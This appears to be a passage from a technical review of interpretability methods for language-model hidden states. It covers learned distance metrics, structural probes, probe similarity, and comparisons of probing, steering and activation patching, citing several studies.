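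*Interpretable Company Similarity with Sparse Autoencoders* (Molinari, Shao et al., 2024) used features from Llama-3.1-8B to group companies by the descriptions in their annual reports. The monthly share returns of companies in the same group had an average correlation of 0.359, compared with 0.219 for groups based on the best embeddings, 0.231 for groups based on official industry codes, and 0.161 for all companies together. The researchers chose the cut-off between groups partly to maximise this correlation, but choosing it each year using only the previous five years of data still gave 0.385 over a slightly shorter period. However, they used different clustering algorithms for the features and the embeddings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the features.

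Sparse features can also save storage. According to *Learning Sparse Representations of Multimodal Content for Enhanced Cold Item Recommendation* (2026), recent studies found that they can outperform other ways of compressing embeddings in recommendation and image retrieval.

### Fitting the distance to labels

With labelled examples, a researcher can choose the directions directly. For a supervised projection like the one in the persona study, M = VVᵀ, where the columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors along the directions the projection keeps.

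Mahalanobis distance weights each direction using a covariance matrix. If that matrix is the within-class covariance S, then M = S⁻¹, and a difference counts more in directions where inputs with the same label vary little. The squared distance between two class averages is then z², the square of the Fisher distance.

Mahalanobis distance works well for comparing a state with class averages. In the earlier two-dimensional example, anxiety moved the state to the right and topic moved it along a diagonal. Assigning each state to the nearer class average gives the correct class 76% of the time with Euclidean distance and more than 99.9% with Mahalanobis distance.

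It helps much less when we compare individual states, because each uninformative direction still adds random variation. The next table uses the earlier example, in which only one of 1,000 coordinates carries the feature. We assume that we know the covariances exactly.

| Choice of M | Needs labels | Feature's share of variance | ABX score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity (Euclidean) | No | 0.025% | 50.4% |
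| C⁻¹ (whitening) | No | 0.08% | 51.2% |
| S⁻¹ (Mahalanobis) | Yes | 0.4% | 56% |
| Fisher's direction only | Yes | 80% | 95% |

Most of the improvement comes from discarding the other 999 directions, not from rescaling them.

Contrastive metric learning trains the matrix B, and so M = BᵀB, on comparisons. If x should lie closer to a than to b, a common loss is

max(0, 1 + d(x, a)² − d(x, b)²).

This loss is zero when the squared distance from x to b exceeds the squared distance from x to a by at least 1. Otherwise, training adjusts B to move x and a closer together and x and b farther apart. The method needs no list of classes, so it suits judgements such as which two recordings of "yeah" sound most alike. The prosody projections described earlier used judgements of this kind.

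### Distances that match a parse tree

Labels can also specify how far apart two items should be. Hewitt and Manning's structural probe (2019) learns a distance that matches a sentence's grammar. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) defines the syntactic distance between two words as the number of steps between them in the parse tree. In "The dog chased the cat", the verb is linked to both nouns, and each noun is linked to its own "the". "Chased" and the second "the" are therefore two steps apart, although they are adjacent in the sentence.

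The probe learns one matrix B for all sentences. *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (2020) describes the aim as making ‖Bhᵢ − Bhⱼ‖² equal the number of links between words i and j in the sentence's tree. Squared distance suits this task because it can represent any tree exactly. If each link is a step of length 1 in a direction perpendicular to all the others, the squared distance between two words equals the number of links between them. Ordinary distance cannot always match a tree. For example, if three words are each one link from the verb and two links from one another, every pair would have to lie on directly opposite sides of the verb, which is impossible with three words.

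After training, an algorithm joins the words into the tree with the shortest total distance, and the researcher compares that tree with the correct one. *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020) points out that untransformed distances do not match the tree because the network encodes more than syntax. Even the learned distances do not show which of two linked words governs the other, so Hewitt and Manning trained a separate probe to predict each word's depth in the tree.

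The distances also leave out the type of each grammatical relation, such as subject or object, according to *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024). An extension called the polar probe predicts both the type and direction of each relation. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) studies it alongside the original probe.

### Comparing probes with one another

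Researchers also measure the similarity between probes, for example to predict whether a probe trained on one kind of lie will detect another. Ying and colleagues found that a cosine weighted by the covariance of the data predicts this much better than the ordinary cosine between the probes' weights.

Suppose hidden states have two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 100 and 0.01. One probe has weights (1, 10) and the other has weights (1, −10). The cosine between the weights is −0.98, which suggests that the probes are nearly opposite. But the second coordinate hardly varies, so the two probes give almost the same scores, with a correlation of +0.98. That correlation is the covariance-weighted cosine,

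uᵀCv / √(uᵀCu · vᵀCv),

where u and v are the probes' weights and C is the covariance of the data on which we compare them.

Ying and colleagues note that this weighting is the opposite of the one for points. A difference of 1 between two states in the second coordinate is ten standard deviations, so C⁻¹ gives it more weight, whereas a probe weight of 1 on that coordinate barely affects the scores, so C gives it less. The two choices are consistent because whitening multiplies the states by C^(−1/2), and keeping a probe's scores the same then requires multiplying its weights by C^(1/2). The ordinary cosine between the new weights equals the weighted cosine between the old ones.

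The table gives their results for each model and subject as R², the share of the variation in AUROC on new datasets explained by a straight-line fit. The calculation in the last column uses the variance of each coordinate but ignores correlations between coordinates.

| Model and datasets | Weighted cosine | Ordinary cosine | Variances only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B, truthfulness | 0.980 | 0.441 | 0.438 |
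| Llama-70B, gender | 0.976 | 0.723 | 0.675 |
| Llama-70B, general language tasks | 0.936 | 0.057 | 0.002 |
| Llama-8B, truthfulness | 0.935 | 0.530 | 0.438 |
| Qwen-7B, truthfulness | 0.994 | 0.656 | 0.717 |

Weighting by individual variances was usually no better than the ordinary cosine, so the correlations between coordinates matter.

The relationship weakens when the reference probe, the one trained on the new dataset, is far from Fisher's direction. With mean-difference probes as the reference, R² fell from 0.98 to 0.79. The theory also predicts different slopes for different datasets when their Fisher distances are small. Ying and colleagues report distances above 20 for every dataset, but they calculated them on training data. For Llama-70B, which has more coordinates than there were training examples, overfitting could produce values this large.

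The method is more useful for explaining transfer than for predicting it. It needs labelled data from the new dataset to train the reference probe, and a researcher with those labels could test the original probe directly.

### When a fitted distance is a probe in another form

A distance fitted to labels is largely another probe, since B computes weighted sums of the coordinates, as a linear probe does, and training chooses the weights to match the labels. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) makes the similar point that a syntactic probe differs from a parser mainly in the researcher's purpose.

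A fitted distance therefore cannot support claims about the original geometry. Anxious sentences that lie close together after a supervised projection may not have been close before it, and a search using the original vectors may not find them. Similarly, recovering a parse tree with a learned B does not show that grammar determines which words are neighbours in the network's original space.

The result can still show that a few directions contain enough information to produce useful neighbours, as long as the researcher tests it on held-out data. As with an ordinary probe, refitting B to shuffled labels should bring the held-out score down to chance.

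Comparison with a PCA projection that has the same number of dimensions, like the one in the persona study, tests whether the improvement comes only from using fewer dimensions.

Holding out whole classes is a harder test, and it does not work for an ordinary probe with a fixed list of labels. A researcher could fit B using recordings of anger, joy and fear, then check whether recordings of sadness lie close to one another. If they do, that would suggest the chosen directions represent something about emotion beyond the three labels used to find them.

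## Whether the model uses what is decodable or prominent

A probe or a fitted distance can reveal a feature that has no effect on the network's output. For example, a language model's hidden states might encode that a customer is anxious, even though the model would give a calm customer the same reply. Researchers therefore test whether a feature affects the output separately from whether it is decodable or prominent, by changing the hidden state during a run and measuring how the output changes.

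### Three ways to change a hidden state

To remove a feature, researchers delete the part of the hidden state that lies along one or more directions, as in the experiments that deleted speaker directions from speech models. Deleting a single probe's direction is usually not enough. Unless the probe's weights point along the difference between the class averages, the averages still differ after the deletion, and a new probe can find that difference. Researchers therefore often train a probe, delete its direction, train another on what remains, and repeat until the probes do no better than guessing.

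In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) removed properties from BERT's representations to measure how much BERT depended on each one for a given task. They found no correlation between how well a probe could decode a property and how much the task depended on it.

Steering adds a vector to the hidden state. If adding a direction for positive sentiment makes positive words more likely, that direction affects the output.

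Activation patching replaces the hidden state at one layer and position with the state from another run. Researchers don't have to choose a direction, but the patch also changes any other information that differs between the two states.

In each case, a random change of the same size shows how much of the effect any disturbance would produce.

### The best probe and the best steering direction

Researchers often use a probe's weights as the steering vector. Sadeghi and Becker tested this choice by both probing and steering with each direction in their family (S + λI)⁻¹D, which approaches the direction of the mean difference D as λ grows.

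A stronger push increases both the steering effect and the side effects, so they compared directions at strengths that gave the same small side effect, measured as the average change in the model's next-word probabilities on 200 unrelated sentences. For truthfulness, the steering effect was the gain in log-probability of the true answer over the best false one. For sentiment, it was the change in the odds of positive rather than negative words after "Overall, the experience was".

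The table gives λ as a multiple of the average within-class variance per coordinate. The ranges cover all values within one standard error of the best result. The last two columns give the steering effect at λ = 1 as a share of the effect of D.

| Feature | Model | Best λ for probing | Best λ for steering | Effect at λ = 1 | Effect at λ = 1, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 1–3 | 316 | 21% | 29% |
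| | Qwen | 1 | 100–316 | 25% | 19% |
| | Gemma | 0.3–1 | 32 | 64% | 130% |
| Sentiment | Llama | 3 | 32 | 76% | 22% |
| | Qwen | 3 | 32 | 79% | 34% |
| | Gemma | 1 | 10–32 | 100% | 54% |

In all six cases, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best probes were. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, while the mean difference scored 0.60 to 0.89. The pattern held in 59 of the 60 combinations of ten layers, three models and two features, although the ranges for probing and steering overlapped in four of those 59. It also held when Sadeghi and Becker rotated the state towards the direction instead of adding a vector, in the four cases where rotation could produce the same side effect.

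The position of the best steering direction is less certain. In the main experiment, the sentiment probe used up to 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24. With this mismatch, an intermediate direction steered sentiment 27% to 56% more strongly than D. When the probe used the same text as the steering prompt, this advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. The 130% figure for Gemma is misleading because matching the texts made D itself much weaker.

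Sadeghi and Becker also fitted linear maps on neutral text to carry directions from one model to another. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUROC of the receiving model's own probes, and the transferred mean differences kept 44–93% of the steering effect. Some of that loss may come from the maps, which were less accurate on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment.

### Why the algebra predicts different directions

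Fisher's weights, w = S⁻¹D, need not point along D. For two equally common classes, the total covariance is C = S + DDᵀ/4, which gives

Cw = (1 + z²/4)D.

Each entry of the vector Cw is the covariance between one coordinate and the probe's score. Real inputs with higher scores therefore tend to be shifted along D, even when w points in a different direction.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, anxiety moves the state one unit to the right and topic moves it along the upward diagonal. Adding D moves the average calm state exactly to the average anxious one. Moving the calm state along Fisher's direction until it is one unit further right also moves it 0.98 units down, which puts it about seven standard deviations off the diagonal on which the anxious states lie. The probe gives this new state an extremely high anxiety score, although no anxious sentence would produce such a state.

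Sadeghi and Becker tested a prediction based on this idea, which assumes that only the part of the push along D affects the output. The directions near the best probe had a cosine of 0.25 to 0.46 with D, and the limit on side effects allowed pushes along them only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong, so they should steer much less effectively. Across 14 directions, the predicted and measured effects correlated at 0.91 to 1.00 in the six cases. The prediction was too low for Gemma, where D has a large component that helps neither probing nor steering.

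### Information missing from the answers

A model can also fail to express information that a probe decodes easily. In *Decodable but Not Actionable*, Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) gave eight language models text descriptions of engineering sketches, listing the shapes and their coordinates. They used a linear probe to identify the relation between two shapes, such as parallel or tangent, from eight options, then asked the models to choose from the same options.

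The scores are macro-F1, which averages a score for each option that is lowered by both missed cases and false alarms. Chance is 0.125. The last column shows the scores of three models after fine-tuning on 400 labelled pairs of shapes.

| Model | Probe | Model's own answers | Answers after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.691 | 0.089 | 0.637 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.716 | 0.141 | 0.680 |
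| OLMo-3-7B | 0.716 | 0.129 | 0.699 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.725 | 0.344 | – |
| Mistral-7B | 0.714 | 0.028 | – |

Mistral chose "coincident" for 99.8% of the pairs. Correcting each model's preference for particular answers raised the eight models' scores to between 0.142 and 0.380, still far below the probes' scores. Four worked examples in the prompt raised Qwen2.5-3B's score only from 0.089 to 0.138.

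The information was therefore available but did not determine the answers. Much of it was available even in networks with random weights, where probes scored 0.475 to 0.546. Decision trees trained directly on the coordinates reached about 0.70, but with only 400 training pairs they reached at most 0.484, compared with 0.611 to 0.627 for probes on the pretrained models.

Fine-tuning can change the models' hidden states as well as the connection between those states and their answers, so its success does not prove that only the connection needed improving. The models might also use the relations despite their poor answers, because a relation could help them predict other parts of a sketch's description.

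Patching doesn't settle whether the model uses the information either. Liang and colleagues added noise to the tokens for one shape and kept the cases in which this changed the probe's prediction. Restoring the original states at layer 4 brought back the probe's original prediction in 75% to 84% of these cases. This shows that the information travels from the early layers to the probe, but they did not measure whether restoring the states changed the model's own answer. When they steered the model from "no constraint" towards "parallel", even the strongest steering produced the intended answer at most 7% of the time, which was no better than random directions overall.

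### What distances and variance say about importance

Researchers disagree about how much the geometry of hidden states reveals about a model's behaviour. Xu argued strongly in *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction* (May 2026) that "distances, not activations, carry meaning". Xu compared the distances between hidden states with the directions that a model's final step uses to predict the next token. In ten models, the distances matched those directions much better than they matched random ones. But in models with at most 1,024 coordinates, late layers gradually lost this match during training, even as predictions improved. A few dominant directions were hiding the match, and removing them restored it.

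Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, argue for a different measure of distance. A language model's final step takes the dot product of the hidden state with a vector for each token, and these products, called logits, determine the probabilities. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that paired transformations of the token vectors and hidden states can leave every probability unchanged. The outputs therefore do not determine ordinary distances, just as with a transformer's queries and keys.

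Park and colleagues choose an inner product (a rule for measuring lengths and angles) that makes concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently. This inner product connects the vectors used for probing with those used for steering. Sadeghi and Becker's result is compatible with that connection, because they compared the directions using the ordinary inner product.

The inner product is a form of whitening, so the earlier objection applies to it. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* finds the perpendicular pattern almost everywhere, including where it should not occur. Ordinary geometry also has some support. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* argues that gradient descent can make independent concepts nearly perpendicular even though the training objective does not require it. In *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry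 in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) report that angles between late-layer states reflect how similar the models' predictions are. They also used this structure to control which token the model predicted.

Lampinen and colleagues show that a feature can have little variance and still control an output. In their small network with one easy and one hard output, they added or subtracted the difference between a feature's two average states. Pushing along the easy feature this way could flip all of its labels without changing any of the hard feature's. Pushing along the hard feature could likewise flip all of its labels without changing the easy feature's, unless the push was extremely large. The hard feature needed a much smaller push. The easy feature accounts for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%, so if flipping a label takes a push about as long as the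 difference between the averages, the hard feature should need a push less than a third as long.

*Representation biases* extends the argument with homomorphic encryption, a way to compute on encrypted data without decrypting it first. Decrypting the result gives what the same computation would have produced on the original data. A system could therefore use a feature that is neither linearly decodable nor visible in distances. The paper treats this as an extreme case. Such computation is usually too slow to be practical, which may hint at why real networks use simpler representations.

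The paper also accepts that prominent features can affect outputs, as the easy feature did. Ignoring variance altogether would cause other problems, because many directions contain only noise. In the small network, at most two dimensions of the last hidden layer can affect the two outputs.

The positions are closer than they first appear, because Park and colleagues do not defend ordinary distance and the critics do not claim that geometry is useless. They still disagree about whether a single distance, used for every input, can identify the differences that affect the output.

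### A small distance that changes the prediction

Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, gives evidence against relying on a single distance, even one based on the model's outputs. This November study measured changes to the final hidden state in two ways. If δₛ and δₜ are the changes in the logits of tokens s and t, pₛ and pₜ are their probabilities, and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, then

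logit distance = (1/V) Σ (δₛ − δₜ)²

prediction change ≈ ½ Σ pₛpₜ(δₛ − δₜ)²,

where both sums run over all pairs of tokens and the approximation holds for small changes. Up to a constant, the logit distance is the squared length in Park and colleagues' geometry. It counts every pair equally, while the prediction change depends almost entirely on the few tokens that are likely to come next.

Suppose "cup" and "glass" are equally likely after "She poured the milk into the", and nothing else is plausible. Raising the logit of "cup" by 1 and lowering that of "glass" by 1 changes their probabilities from 50% each to 88% and 12%. The same changes to two very unlikely tokens move the logits the same distance but hardly affect the prediction.

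Xu sorted the directions of the final hidden state by how strongly they affect the logits, then replaced the state's component along the weakest 5% with its average. In all ten models, this moved the logits less than random changes of the same length did, but it changed the prediction several times as much on average. Depending on the model, it changed the prediction more than random changes did in only 47% to 68% of texts. The average was large because, in some texts, these weak directions accounted for much of the difference between the two most likely tokens.

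Variance is still relevant. When Xu removed some directions from the final step, a method that accounted for the hidden states' variance along each direction did the least damage in most models. The study covers only the final hidden state, so the disagreement between distance and prediction may be larger or smaller in earlier layers.

### What interventions cannot show

Adding a vector can move a model into a state that no input would produce. A change in the output then shows what the model can do in that state, which may differ from what it normally does. Xu acknowledges this problem and also tried replacing the weak component with one from another text, whose most likely next token was the first text's second most likely. In almost every model, this shifted the odds towards that token more than a random replacement of the same length did. The component came from a real input, but its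 combination with the rest of the state may still be unnatural.

Keeping the side effect equal does not remove the problem, because Sadeghi and Becker measured it on neutral sentences. Two pushes that disturb those sentences equally may still disturb the task by different amounts.

The size of an effect also depends on how close the model already was to another answer. In a separate experiment, Sadeghi and Becker steered the same three models towards replying "I don't know". Steering raised the share of these replies by 18 to 44 percentage points when a model's wrong answer rarely recurred in repeated samples, but by only 2 to 5 points when the same wrong answer kept recurring. Even steering in a random direction raised the share by 1 to 9 points when the wrong answer rarely recurred.

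If shifting a representation along a probe's weights doesn't change a model's behavior, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the feature. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) studied a model that controls a robot using camera images and written instructions. A linear probe on an early layer explained 95% of the variation in how much of the task remained. They shifted that layer's state along the probe's weights, far enough that the probe's prediction moved ahead by 20% of the task. The predictions of probes at later layers did not change, and the robot's actions did not come close to those of the later stage.

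But Bhardwaj and colleagues tried steering only along the probe's own direction, which Sadeghi and Becker's results suggest may be a poor choice. The probe may also have measured the wrong thing. When Bhardwaj and colleagues changed the object named in the instruction, the probe's reading barely changed, so it probably reflected progress visible in the images, regardless of the requested task.

Successful steering can mislead too. *Representation biases* warns that strong steering may overwhelm other mechanisms that normally contribute to the same output, making one feature look like the only cause. Researchers also tend to choose features for these experiments using PCA, clustering or regression, so they may never test a less prominent feature that the network relies on.
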